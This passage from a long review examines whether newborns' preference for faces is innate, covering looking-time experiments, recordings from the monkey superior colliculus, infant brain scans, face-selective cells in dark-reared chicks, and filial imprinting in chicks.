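Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, argues instead that newborns have a much more detailed representation of faces than three dots, partly because they look longer at faces that adults find attractive. Johnson and colleagues think even this preference could come from the coarse arrangement of light and dark.

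Another proposal needs no stored face pattern. It holds that the spacing of a baby's eyes is close enough to the spacing of features in a face for the images from the two eyes to reinforce each other. Wilkinson and colleagues built this process into a robot, which reproduced several of the newborn results. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, consider it the strongest explanation so far. But it does not explain why newborns prefer upright faces to upside-down ones, so they suggest adding a bias towards the upper visual field.

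### How strong the preference is

In the largest and most recent of these looking experiments, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026, *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*) analysed 130 newborns with an average age of 33 hours. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 20 cm from a laptop that played a silent 70-second video. One side showed a woman smiling and moving her head, and the other showed a Newton's cradle, a desk toy in which hanging balls swing and knock against each other. Observers who did not know which side the face was on measured where the baby looked.

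The babies spent an average of 54.75% of their looking time on the face and the rest on the toy. The standardised effect size (*d*) was 0.26, meaning that the average preference was about a quarter as large as the typical spread between babies. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 60% of babies would have looked longer at the face. Girls spent 58.5% of their looking time on the face and boys 51.2%, so the boys had almost no preference on average.

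Khan and colleagues matched the two videos for size and approximate speed of movement, but made the toy look unlike a face. They acknowledge that the babies could have been responding to top-heaviness, colour, contrast or the way living things move. The experiment therefore shows a modest preference for a moving face over one toy, but cannot show that newborns have a template for faces.

| Experiment | Babies | What they saw | Average looking time | Ratio |
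|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umilta and colleagues | 20 | Face arrangement v. the same squares upside down | 55.6 s v. 32.8 s | 1.7 |
| Umilta and colleagues | 15 | Less visible face v. more visible non-face | 79.5 s v. 49.1 s | 1.6 |
| Turati and colleagues | 16 | Top-heavy non-face v. bottom-heavy non-face | 53.9 s v. 37.6 s | 1.4 |
| Turati and colleagues | 15 | Face v. top-heavy non-face | 41.1 s v. 34.7 s (not reliable) | 1.2 |
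| Turati and colleagues | 15 | Non-face in upper half v. face in lower half | 44.2 s v. 22.9 s | 1.9 |
| Khan and colleagues | 130 | Moving face v. swinging toy | 32.0 s v. 24.8 s | 1.3 |

The ratio for Khan and colleagues is slightly higher here because it is calculated from average times in seconds rather than from each baby's percentage. Most of the older experiments gave larger ratios. Their simpler patterns may explain this, but small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

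Small samples also weaken the top-heavy account, which relies partly on the 15 babies who showed no reliable preference between a face and a top-heavy non-face. An experiment with 15 babies would miss an effect as small as the one in Khan and colleagues' data more than 80% of the time. Newborns could have a slight preference for faces as such, in addition to a stronger one for top-heavy patterns.

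### Could the babies have learned it already?

The babies in Turati and colleagues' experiments had already been seeing faces for one to four days, and the researchers accept that their results cannot show whether the preference is innate. Newborns learn about faces quickly. In one experiment that Reynolds and Roth describe, babies about 45 hours old preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after an average of only four hours with her. In another, which tested one- to five-day-olds, the cortical response to faces was stronger in babies who were only hours or days older.

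A preference at nine minutes is harder to explain this way. Morton and Johnson add that if babies were learning to prefer faces, older newborns should show a stronger preference. Among the 41 babies in their second tracking experiment, the preference was slightly weaker in older babies, though not reliably so. Among 20 babies tested on their second day, it was clearly weaker in the older ones.

Learning could also begin before birth. In an exploratory experiment, researchers shone three lights through the mother's abdomen and found that fetuses moved more when the lights formed a top-heavy triangle. If other laboratories confirm this, the bias cannot come from seeing faces after birth. Spontaneous activity in the fetal brain might have helped to form it, and Reynolds and Roth mention a computer simulation in which such activity produced a similar preference. The bias would still count as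 innate, since this activity does not come from the senses.

Newborns' rapid learning of the mother's face is also hard to reconcile with Morton and Johnson's timetable. In their theory, Conlern does not direct looking until two months, yet two-day-olds already act on what they have learned about a particular face. Either some subcortical circuit learns too, or the cortex influences looking earlier than the theory allows.

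A baby's preference for its mother's face seems to depend on her voice. Newborns preferred their mother's face if they had heard her speak since birth, and showed no preference if they had not. One plausible reason is that the voice, familiar from the womb, prompts the baby to learn the face that comes with it. The baby would then have learned the teaching signal before birth, so not every useful early signal would have to be innate.

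### Speech, living movement and sudden sounds

Newborns prefer speech to many other sounds. Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker found that babies a few days old sucked more on a dummy to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with similar pitch and timing. In later work, newborns liked monkey calls as much as speech, but three-month-olds preferred speech. The bias therefore seems to start broad and become more specific with experience.

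Speech is weaker evidence for innate signals than faces are, because a fetus can hear. Newborns prefer the language their mother speaks, and they must have learned this preference. In a study that Blumberg and Adolph discuss, newborns of French mothers lay face down on a small skateboard and moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers took this as evidence of cortical networks ready to recognise the native language, but they did not find a matching effect in newborns of English-speaking mothers. Newborns may also be able to tell languages apart without hearing rhythm, which researchers had long thought they relied on. UMD Linguistics, in *Leslie and crew in Developmental Science* (2026), describes simulations by Leslie Famularo and colleagues that reproduced newborns' ability to distinguish certain languages without any information about timing.

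Living movement provides a cleaner test. Francesca Simion, Lucia Regolin and Hermann Bulf showed two-day-old babies points of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen. The babies looked longer at these than at points moving randomly, and longer at the upright hen than at an upside-down one. They are very unlikely to have learned this from watching hens. The bias doesn't distinguish people from other animals, but most of the living movement around a baby comes from people anyway.

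Newborns also turn towards things other than people. If someone shakes a rattle to one side, a newborn will often turn its head towards it after a few seconds. This response weakens during the second and third months and returns at about four months, much as the preference for faces dips and recovers. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation, in which a subcortical reflex gives way to cortical control.

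Movement at the edge of vision has a similar effect. Newborns follow a moving object in saccades, each made only after the object has moved about 10 degrees to one side. Morton and Johnson therefore suggest that the paddle experiments really measured repeated orienting. This would explain why a pattern shown straight ahead produced no preference at five weeks. Umilta and colleagues did find a preference with still patterns near the centre of view, though the babies still had to turn towards one side or the other for each pair.

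Morton and Johnson report that newborns oriented much more strongly to a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than to a drawing of a face. A newborn's attention in an ordinary room therefore depends on several competing biases. The superior colliculus receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, so it could combine them. An adult who leans over a cot and talks is a moving, top-heavy, noisy target that fits most of these biases at once.

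### Which part of the brain moves the eyes

Umilta and colleagues tested whether the colliculus influences the preference for faces by covering one eye of each of 15 newborns and showing patterns on either side. On the outer side of the open eye's view, the babies turned towards the face an average of 2.13 times and towards the upside-down version 1.47 times. On the side nearest the nose, they turned 1.80 and 1.73 times. The outer side has the stronger connection to the colliculus, and this imbalance is greater than in the route to the cortex, so Umilta and colleagues attribute the preference to the colliculus. The evidence is suggestive, since the two routes differ only in degree. Cell recordings in monkeys provide a more direct test.

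Blumberg and Adolph also use evidence from strokes to support their broader claim that the brainstem, rather than the cortex, produces nearly all of a newborn's movements. A stroke in an adult's motor cortex often causes immediate paralysis. After a similar stroke around the time of birth, doctors can detect no movement problem at first, and the disability typically appears at six months or later. We would expect this if the motor cortex has little to do with movement before then. In one-week-old rats, cells in the red nucleus, a midbrain structure, become active before a forelimb moves, and stimulating them produces movement. Reid, Sattler and Dooley (2026), in *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development*, likewise describe brainstem nuclei as the source of limb movements in infant rats and many other mammals.

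Replying to their critics in *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) add that magnetic stimulation of a newborn's motor cortex can produce electrical activity in the arm muscles without moving the arm. They compare humans with rats, cats and macaques on a common developmental timescale and infer that the human motor cortex is unlikely to influence movement before six months.

The argument is much stronger for limbs than for eyes. Blumberg and Adolph admit that they found no experiment in any species that tested when the developing cortex begins to move the eyes by stimulating it. Their evidence about eye movements is indirect. For example, adults show a burst of activity in the parietal cortex just before a planned eye movement, but six-month-olds do not. If the cortex has a weak influence from the start, as Liu and colleagues think, it could contribute to a preference as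 small as the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

If Blumberg and Adolph are right about the eyes, a newborn's looking preferences reflect what its subcortical circuits select, which supports the idea of an innate subcortical bias. But those preferences are then very weak evidence about what the newborn's cortex has learned, because it could already distinguish faces well without being able to affect behaviour.

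### From looking to learning

Looking times can establish that a bias exists, but failing to find one is less informative. The two-day-olds who preferred their mother's face looked longer at the stranger once they had seen their mother's face repeatedly during the test. They still recognized her, but familiarity had changed what interested them. The same problem affects Morton and Johnson's looking task, in which 19-week-olds looked less at the drawn face than at the altered versions. The researchers suggested that these babies already knew faces too well to find a still drawing interesting. In a later experiment, five-month-olds again preferred the face when its features moved, which supports this explanation.

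The measured bias is also small compared with what a large head start would require. Babies in Khan and colleagues' experiment spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. A baby with no preference would need about 10% more looking time to see the face for as long. This figure applies only to a choice between one face and one toy, both already in front of the baby. In a room where faces come and go at the edge of vision, turning towards them could matter much more, and nobody can calculate that effect from a laptop experiment.

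These experiments also do not show whether the bias does anything besides determine what the baby sees. Morton and Johnson list several ways in which Conspec might affect Conlern. It could only turn the eyes towards faces. It could signal the cortex to learn whenever it detects a face, which would be a form of gating. Or it could filter the visual information that reaches the learning process. All three would produce the same looking times in a newborn. Morton and Johnson considered the first possibility the simplest, and Johnson and colleagues think it is enough to explain the evidence from chicks.

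Natural differences between babies cannot show whether later learning depends on an early preference for social things. Newborns with a family history of autism show a weaker preference, but a link between this and later social development would not show that one caused the other, because the same genes could affect both.

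## Recordings from the midbrain and from inexperienced brains

Morton and Johnson placed Conspec, their proposed innate face detector, in the superior colliculus based on behavioural and anatomical evidence. For the next two decades, most researchers who recorded from collicular cells showed monkeys spots, gratings and simple patches, so there was little evidence about how the cells respond to faces.

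To confirm the proposal, researchers would have to study an animal that has never seen a face, find cells in its colliculus that respond more to faces than to other things, and show that the response doesn't depend on the cortex. Nobody has done this, but researchers have recorded face responses in the colliculus of adult monkeys, measured cortical activity in human newborns, and found face-selective cells in the forebrains of inexperienced chicks.

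### Face-like patterns in the monkey colliculus

Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 cells in the upper layers of the colliculus in two adult macaques. The monkeys looked at photographs and line drawings of faces, pairs of eyes, geometric shapes, and three dark blobs on a bright oval, the sort of pattern that attracts newborns. The pictures activated 216 of the cells, and the blob patterns activated them fastest. However, the blob patterns gave off four to eleven times as much total light as the photographs, and collicular cells respond more to brighter things. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, because the square and the pairs of eyes were just as bright, but the result is weak evidence about real faces.

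Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, used pictures that were easier to compare. In each drawing, the same eyes, eyebrows and mouth were either arranged as a face or scattered at random inside one of four outlines. The drawings in each set were almost equally bright. On average, the 146 cells responded sooner and more strongly to the face arrangement, whether the drawings were white on black or black on white.

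However, the cells responded about as strongly to upside-down faces as to upright ones, whereas newborns prefer upright faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, therefore consider it premature to call these responses specific to faces. The cells might instead be responding to symmetry, which a face has either way up and randomly scattered features usually lack. The combined activity of the 32 cells that cover the centre of view did distinguish upright faces from upside-down ones, but only between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

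These central cells also showed the strongest preference for faces. During the first 100 milliseconds, cells that cover the rest of the view responded more to a drawing with features than to a blank outline, but showed no clear preference for features arranged as a face. This is a problem for the theory, because a detector that turns a baby's eyes towards faces has to notice a face off to one side. The monkeys in both experiments had also practised telling the patterns apart for rewards, and Nguyen and colleagues' monkeys had done so for about 11 months.

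### A face response that depends on the cortex

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, dealt with several of these problems. They showed two adult macaques 150 images, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five groups for contrast, size, and the amount of coarse and fine detail. Each image appeared about 8 degrees from where the monkey was looking.

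The 222 cells began to respond after about 40 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, roughly half of them distinguished between categories, and almost all of those responded most to faces. Cells in the temporal cortex, which contains the best-known face-processing areas, usually start to distinguish objects only after 80 to 100 milliseconds. A second wave of activity in the colliculus peaked at 110 milliseconds. By then, about equal numbers of the selective cells responded most to faces, to fruit and to manufactured objects, perhaps because signals had arrived from higher cortical areas.

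To measure how much information these responses carried, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, on the activity of all the cells. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. The classifier separated faces from everything else with 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100. Using only the early response, it distinguished monkey faces from human faces 69% of the time, but upright faces from upside-down ones only 59%, which is low for a circuit that is supposed to explain why newborns prefer upright faces.

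The colliculus receives visual input from V1 and directly from the retina, so the researchers then tested which source the face signal comes from. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences cells, into the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic relay to V1. This left the direct fibres from the retina intact. If those fibres carried the face signal, it should have remained in the colliculus.

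After the injection, the collicular cells lost nearly all their visual responses, including those to faces. The monkeys also failed to look at 90% of targets in the affected part of their view, compared with 13% before. The cells still fired normally when there was nothing to see, so the drug had not simply shut them down. Primates have no known connection from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the colliculus, so the signal most likely goes through V1. In these adult monkeys, the retina's direct fibres to the colliculus produced almost no visual response on their own, although researchers had speculated that these fibres support a range of visual functions, as Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024) note in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*.

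This is a serious problem for the idea of a route that bypasses the cortex. In the adult monkey, the signal seems to pass through the cortex before it reaches the colliculus. In human babies, the route through V1 becomes dominant only after about two months. If the newborn colliculus depends on V1 as heavily as the adult monkey's does, it is hard to see how it could favour faces nine minutes after birth.

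The direct fibres may have more influence in a newborn and lose it as V1 matures, much as the newborn marmoset's pathway through the pulvinar shrinks with age. People with brain damage also provide some evidence for a bypass. Le and colleagues cite a patient with damage to the visual cortex who could distinguish normal faces from rearranged ones without being aware of seeing them. In another patient, who had lost the cortex, pulvinar and lateral geniculate nucleus on one side, the remaining colliculus still responded differently to different arrangements of shapes. But a brain can reorganise in the years after an injury, whereas it has no time to do so in the muscimol experiments.

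Alternatively, V1 may already work well enough at birth to supply a rough signal. Yu and colleagues simulated V1 as filters that each respond to edges of a particular tilt, size and position. A classifier using only their output separated faces from other images about 80% of the time and did poorly on other pairs of categories, much like the early collicular response. A simulation of the lateral geniculate nucleus did much worse. The signal therefore needs very little cortical processing, and a builder could make a rough face detector without copying the circuits of the colliculus.

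The signal could be innate even if it depends on V1. Byrnes's argument against wiring innate reactions to cortical cells is weaker for cells that detect edges, because these are more predictable than cells in higher areas. Genes might therefore be able to specify how the colliculus combines their signals. The simulation can't show that genes do this, because Yu and colleagues trained its classifier on labelled images of faces.

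### Why adult monkeys cannot settle the matter

An adult macaque has looked at faces for years, so its colliculus could have learned to respond to them by adjusting the connections it receives from V1. This would produce the same recordings as an innate detector. Yu and colleagues claim only that a similar preference at birth, if there is one, could explain why newborns look at faces.

Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the debate about development. It would show whether the preference exists at birth, but the researchers would still have to silence the route through V1 to find out whether the preference depends on the cortex. Richard Krauzlis, who led the work, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers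 discover new face detecting brain circuit* that the collicular response may drive the development of more advanced face processing. Nobody has tested this by removing the response from a young animal.

The same difficulty applies to newer recordings of how collicular cells respond to facial expressions. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) again found an early preference for faces, in about half of the macaque cells that responded to images. Between 10% and 15% of cells also responded differently to different expressions after about 50 milliseconds, and most of these responded most strongly to threat or fear. Their September 2026 preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, separates the cells into two groups with little overlap, one with an early preference for threatening faces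 and the other with a later preference for fearful ones.

If newborns had such cells, the colliculus could point the eyes at a face and also label it as threatening or frightened before the cortex had learned what those expressions look like. Byrnes's theory requires innate reactions of roughly this kind. But an adult monkey has had many chances to learn which expressions come before an attack.

### What scans and electrodes show in human babies

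Researchers can't put electrodes into the colliculus of a healthy baby, so they use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, mostly from the cortex. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) used EEG with babies one to four days old. They made simple patterns appear and disappear at a steady rhythm, so that the brain's response had the same rhythm and stood out from its other activity. An upright face-like pattern produced a stronger response than the same pattern upside down. The researchers estimated that the difference came from a network, mainly in the right half of the brain, that partly overlaps with the one adults use for faces.

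The result suggests that the cortex responds to faces much earlier than Morton and Johnson's timetable implies. However, scalp recordings locate activity only approximately, and the babies had already been seeing faces for at least a day. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that the activity may have started in subcortical structures and spread to the cortex. If the colliculus detects a face and sends a signal through the pulvinar to the cortex, the electrodes will still record a cortical response.

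In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025) tested babies with an average age of about five hours. All were born by planned caesarean, and hospital staff tried to keep their faces at a distance from the babies before the test. Each baby saw one woman's face for a minute, then a random mix of that face, 50 new faces and a chessboard. The response recorded over the left side of the head differed between the familiar face and the new ones. If this result holds up, a newborn's cortex can learn something about a particular face within a minute.

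Only 11 of the 23 babies provided usable EEG data, with about 15 good trials for each kind of picture. The evidence that they processed faces differently from objects is even weaker. New faces produced a slower response than the chessboard, but each baby saw the chessboard up to 50 times and each new face only once, so repetition could explain the delay. One later response was larger for faces than for the chessboard, but the two differ in so many ways that this can't show a response specific to faces.

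Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, locates activity more precisely. Emory University's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* describes a 2020 experiment in which Frederik Kamps, Daniel Dilks and colleagues scanned 30 sleeping babies aged 6 to 57 days (average 27). Activity in two cortical regions that adults use for faces rose and fell together, as did activity in two regions that adults use for places. The pattern was somewhat stronger in 24 adults. Dilks concludes that the networks are already connected and "essentially awaiting the relevant information".

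At 27 days, though, a baby has already taken in relevant information. Regions that fire together during sleep also may not respond to faces when the baby is awake. The scans are better evidence that the cortex has an early plan of which areas work together than that it contains knowledge about faces. Byrnes's version of learning from scratch allows for such a plan.

*Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* (2025) reports that coordination within a right-sided cortical pathway that processes moving, talking faces was already strong shortly after birth, and that its strength predicted how much babies attended to faces at four months. The coordination also increased with age, presumably because of social experience, so even a scan soon after birth may not measure an untrained cortex.

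Evidence that babies' cortex responds selectively to faces is stronger for slightly older infants. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined fMRI data from 65 babies aged 2.6 to 9.6 months who had watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes, and found that face-selective responses emerge early in several cortical regions. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) describe the findings for infants under four months as mixed, especially when pictures appear in quick succession.

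O'Doherty and colleagues found visual categories in the cortex of two-month-old infants. They left out faces because people may have specialised mechanisms for them, and their 12 categories included towels, fences and shopping carts. It is hard to imagine an innate signal for any of these, so the young cortex either learns categories quickly from ordinary visual experience or begins with a general structure that separates many kinds of things. In both cases, it would not need a specific subcortical signal for each category.

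The artificial network that arranged the pictures much as the babies did had already been trained on other pictures. An untrained version matched the babies less well. This strengthens the case for learning, though evolution could have supplied some of the same features.

The researchers' own data may help to separate the two. Of the 130 two-month-olds, 29 were premature, and the researchers counted every baby's age from its due date. The premature babies had therefore been seeing for longer than full-term babies of the same corrected age. If visual experience produces the categories, they should be clearer in the premature group, unless being born early has held back the development of the cortex. The researchers plan to compare the groups in later work.

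### Face-selective cells in inexperienced chicks

Chicks allow a much cleaner test, because they can see and walk soon after hatching and an experimenter can control everything they see. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) hatched six chicks in the dark and housed each alone in a cage with non-reflective walls, so it never saw another chick or its own reflection. Anyone who handled or fed the chicks wore a black mask over the whole face.

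Between the 8th and 12th days after the chicks hatched, the researchers recorded from 540 cells in the caudolateral nidopallium, an area at the back of the forebrain that combines information from several senses. The chicks saw a head outline with dots for two eyes and a beak. In other pictures, the dots were upside down or in a line, or some were missing. The researchers counted a cell as face-selective if its response to the upright face differed from its response to each of the other six patterns for at least a tenth of a second.

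Forty-three cells, or 8%, met this standard. The researchers shuffled the trial labels to estimate how many would do so by chance, and got 20 cells, or 3.7%. Most of the 43 responded at least twice as strongly to the face as to the other patterns on average. The line of dots was as top-heavy as the face, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns can't explain the result.

The count of 43 cells selective for the upright face is weaker evidence than it seems. The same method identified 39 cells selective for the beak, 33 for the upside-down face and 33 for the line of dots, all somewhat more than the 20 expected by chance, and the difference between 43 and 33 is small enough to arise by chance. The strength of the selectivity is better evidence, since only the upright-face cells passed the statistical test by a clearly wider margin than the false positives from shuffled trials. A classifier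 that used the average activity of all the recorded cells also identified the upright face 24% of the time, compared with about 9% expected from guessing among 11 patterns.

In *Face processing in animal models*, Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024) liken this part of the chick's brain to the human prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and decisions. A forebrain that learned entirely from scratch should not contain cells tuned to a pattern the animal has never seen. The chick recordings are therefore some of the most direct evidence against the idea that all useful structure in the forebrain comes from experience, and they fit Zador's view that the genome specifies some of it in advance.

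One defense of learning from scratch is that the forebrain cells could have inherited their selectivity from the optic tectum, the bird's version of the colliculus, through which their area receives much of its visual input. If cells in the tectum already respond more to faces, some of the forebrain cells that receive their signals will too, even if the forebrain cells' own connections are random. Byrnes's theory allows this. Kobylkov and colleagues also think that the cells they recorded may reflect detection elsewhere. In about a third of the cells, the longest selective response began only after the face had disappeared from the screen, which is far too late for a circuit that first detects faces.

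The chicks' inexperience was also limited to faces. They had spent a week looking at their cages, their food and masked people, and had learned that a blank head outline on the screen often meant a mealworm. None of this obviously favours two dots above one over the inverted pattern, but general visual experience could still have shaped the cells. Spontaneous activity before hatching might also have trained them, in which case the forebrain would have learned its selectivity from an innate signal.

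Finally, the chick forebrain lacks the six-layered neocortex of mammals, and Kobylkov and colleagues accept that it has no direct equivalent of the primate face areas. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that fMRI of one-month-old monkeys showed only a broad, unselective response to faces. But fMRI averages over huge numbers of cells and could miss a few scattered face cells. Earlier recordings from infant monkeys did find individual face cells, though they responded more weakly than in adults.

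Other work with chicks makes a subcortical source more likely. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that damage to several parts of the chick's forebrain has impaired visual learning but has not removed the tendency to orient towards other chickens. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, showed visually inexperienced chicks a stuffed hen and then found a higher density of recently active cells in part of the amygdala. A hen has many features besides a face, so this result doesn't identify a face detector, but it gives researchers another region to study.

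The missing experiment is to record from the optic tectum of chicks that have never seen a face, and then to silence the tectum while recording from the forebrain. The forebrain area also receives visual input by a route that bypasses the tectum, so its cells should still respond to pictures. If they no longer distinguished faces, their selectivity would depend on signals from the tectum. If they still did, the forebrain itself would probably have some innate knowledge of faces, unless the selectivity came from the other route.

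## Filial imprinting in chicks

Nobody knows exactly how a chick's brain detects a face, but researchers know more about the learning that follows. Within hours the chick learns to recognise one particular object, normally its mother, and prefers to follow it over anything else. Zoologists call this filial imprinting. It is the best-understood case of an innate bias working alongside a separate learning system, because an experimenter can remove the tissue that does the learning and then see which object the chick approaches.

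Species differ in how much they rely on learning to recognize a companion. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) recounts the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that newly hatched greylag geese would follow a human keeper but newly hatched curlews would not. Lorenz concluded that curlews innately recognize the right companion, while geese learn to do so from experience. In chicks, this recognition is partly innate and partly learned.

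### From the egg to a preference

A typical experiment begins in a dark incubator, so the chick has seen nothing when it hatches. About a day later, the experimenter puts it in a running wheel in front of a conspicuous object, which the chick tries to run towards. A chick that can get close will snuggle up and twitter softly, and it gives shrill calls if the object disappears. After an hour or two, the chick goes back into the dark until it is tested. The object provides no food or warmth, so neither can be the reward for learning about it.

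Chicks start with some simple biases, such as approaching red and blue objects more readily than yellow and green ones. Their bias towards hens takes longer to appear and needs a trigger. In one experiment, dark-reared chicks about 24 hours old spent two one-hour periods in running wheels, still in darkness. Two hours later they showed no preference between a rotating red box and a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. By the next day they preferred the fowl. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not develop this preference.

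According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), light or a hen's call can also trigger the preference, but only between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching. None of these triggers shows the chick what a hen looks like, so the preference counts as innate even though it appears only when triggered.

Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn tested which parts of a hen attract chicks by comparing whole stuffed fowls with parts of them. Chicks preferred an intact bird to a box covered with small pieces of its skin, but liked a head and neck alone as much as the whole bird. They also liked a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat as much as the hen. When Mayer and colleagues repeated the comparison between an intact hen and a scrambled one, all nine of their visually inexperienced chicks ran more towards the intact hen, though on average only 64% of their running was in its direction.

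Chicks also have a bias towards things that move like animals. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks that had never seen anything before approached animated points of light that moved like a living animal, and that a cat's movements attracted them as much as a hen's. Neither bias is specific to the chick's mother, or even to its species. Beside a nest, though, they usually lead the chick to its mother, because the nearest animal is likely to be the hen.

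### The red box and the blue cylinder

Researchers measure imprinting by giving the chick a choice between a familiar object and a new one. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's total approach that is towards the familiar object. A chick that turns the wheel 80 times towards the familiar object and 20 times towards the new one scores 80. A score of 100 is a complete preference for the familiar object and 50 is no preference, although a chick that doesn't move at all also gets 50.

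Many experiments use a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside. Half the chicks train with one and half with the other. If both groups prefer the object they trained with, the preference must come from learning, since an innate liking for red would shift both groups toward the box.

In *Filial Imprinting*, McCabe (2026) reports that 15 minutes of training with either object gave chicks a preference that lasted at least two days, and that an hour of training produced about the same preference score. However, when researchers showed some of the chicks the other object for half an hour the next day, the preference weakened in those trained for 15 minutes but not in those trained for an hour.

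The timing of sleep after training also matters. In another experiment, chicks trained with the red box for two hours in total, then had six hours of rest either before or after six hours in which the wheel turned briefly every half hour to keep them from sleeping properly. At the end, the chicks that rested first scored 84.8 on average. Those that rested second scored 56.2, which was not reliably different from no preference.

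Training can also overcome an existing preference. Researchers tested chicks before training, then exposed each one to the object it had liked less. The average score for that object rose from 39.8 to 73.0. Because the researchers chose each chick's less favoured object, the average would have risen somewhat towards 50 by chance, but not as far as 73.0.

Chicks seem to have a drive that helps them gather varied experience. After 15 minutes with a red or yellow stimulus, they pressed a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they pressed it to see the familiar one. A brief preference for novelty might lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides before settling on her. This preference resembles the curiosity that Byrnes expects a learner to need, although no experimenter removed it to test what the chicks would then fail to learn.

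The chick can also use timing to decide which views belong together. Chicks that saw two views of a model hen in quick alternation later took longer to learn to tell the views apart than chicks that saw them at longer intervals. Continuity in time therefore seems to serve partly as a label, as Marblestone and colleagues suggested it could for a cortical learner.

### Removing the learning system

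Chicks store what they learn about the object in the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a region on both sides of the forebrain. It makes up about 3% of the volume of the telencephalon, the main part of the forebrain, according to *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*. Chicks also need it to learn to avoid something after a single bad experience, so its role isn't limited to imprinting.

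One experiment suggests that the IMM does little to restrict what a chick can learn. Researchers stimulated the IMM electrically for five hours in total, with 1.5 bursts of pulses a second in some chicks and 4.5 in others. They later placed each chick between two lights flashing at those rates, and it went towards the light that matched its earlier stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect.

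Removing the IMM from both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting on a box or cylinder. Damage less than three hours after training also disrupts the memory, but *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* explains that by 26 hours, a second store can support the memory without the IMM. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) found signs that this later memory is spread across several regions.

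Researchers discovered the hen preference because removing the IMM affected some chicks more than others. Those trained with a box lost their preference for it, but those trained with a stuffed fowl lost only part of theirs. Later tests showed that chicks without an IMM still have the predisposition towards hens, but they cannot learn to recognise an individual. A normal chick that spends four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl can tell it from another with similar plumage, but a chick whose IMM was removed beforehand cannot. The predisposition alone would lead a chick to hens without teaching it which hen is its mother.

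Chemical experiments support the same separation. Johnson and colleagues report that a toxin that depletes forebrain noradrenaline reduced preference severely in chicks trained with a red box but only mildly in chicks trained with a stuffed hen. Testosterone levels correlated with the strength of preference for the hen but not for the box.

The two parts are separable but not completely independent. McCabe describes chicks that preferred a scrambled fowl to an intact one and had more activity in the IMM than chicks with the usual preference. The predisposition may therefore influence the IMM without needing it. Imprinting also depends on parts of the forebrain outside the IMM. In *Imprinting modulates processing of visual information in the visual wulst of chicks*, damage to the wulst, a visual area on top of the forebrain, left most chicks approaching every picture regardless of its shape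 or colour, and they showed no sign of having learned which picture was familiar.

To test whether a learner needs innate signals, a more useful experiment would remove the predisposition and leave the IMM intact. Researchers would first have to establish which cells produce the predisposition. Because it appears slowly, learning can be tested before it emerges, which partly substitutes for removing it. Chicks trained with the box or the fowl at 24 hours old already differed in their preferences two hours later, when untrained chicks showed no sign of favouring the fowl. The difference was just as large the next day. The learning system can evidently work before the hen preference appears.

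### Thyroid hormone and the sensitive period

Chicks imprint most easily during the first three days after hatching, a sensitive period when experience has an unusually strong effect. Thyroid hormone helps start this period. The thyroid gland releases a less active form of the hormone into the blood, and an enzyme in the walls of the brain's blood vessels converts it to the active form, T3. Levels of T3 in the brain peak just before hatching, and imprinting training brings more of it into the brain.

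Researchers have both blocked this supply and added to it. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) injected some one-day-old chicks with a drug that blocks the conversion to T3, then trained them with a rotating red toy. These chicks imprinted much less strongly than chicks injected without the drug. Four-day-old chicks are normally too old to imprint, but those given T3 imprinted more strongly than those that were not. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* adds that injecting T3 into the IMM alone can reopen the period, and that this takes about half an hour to work.

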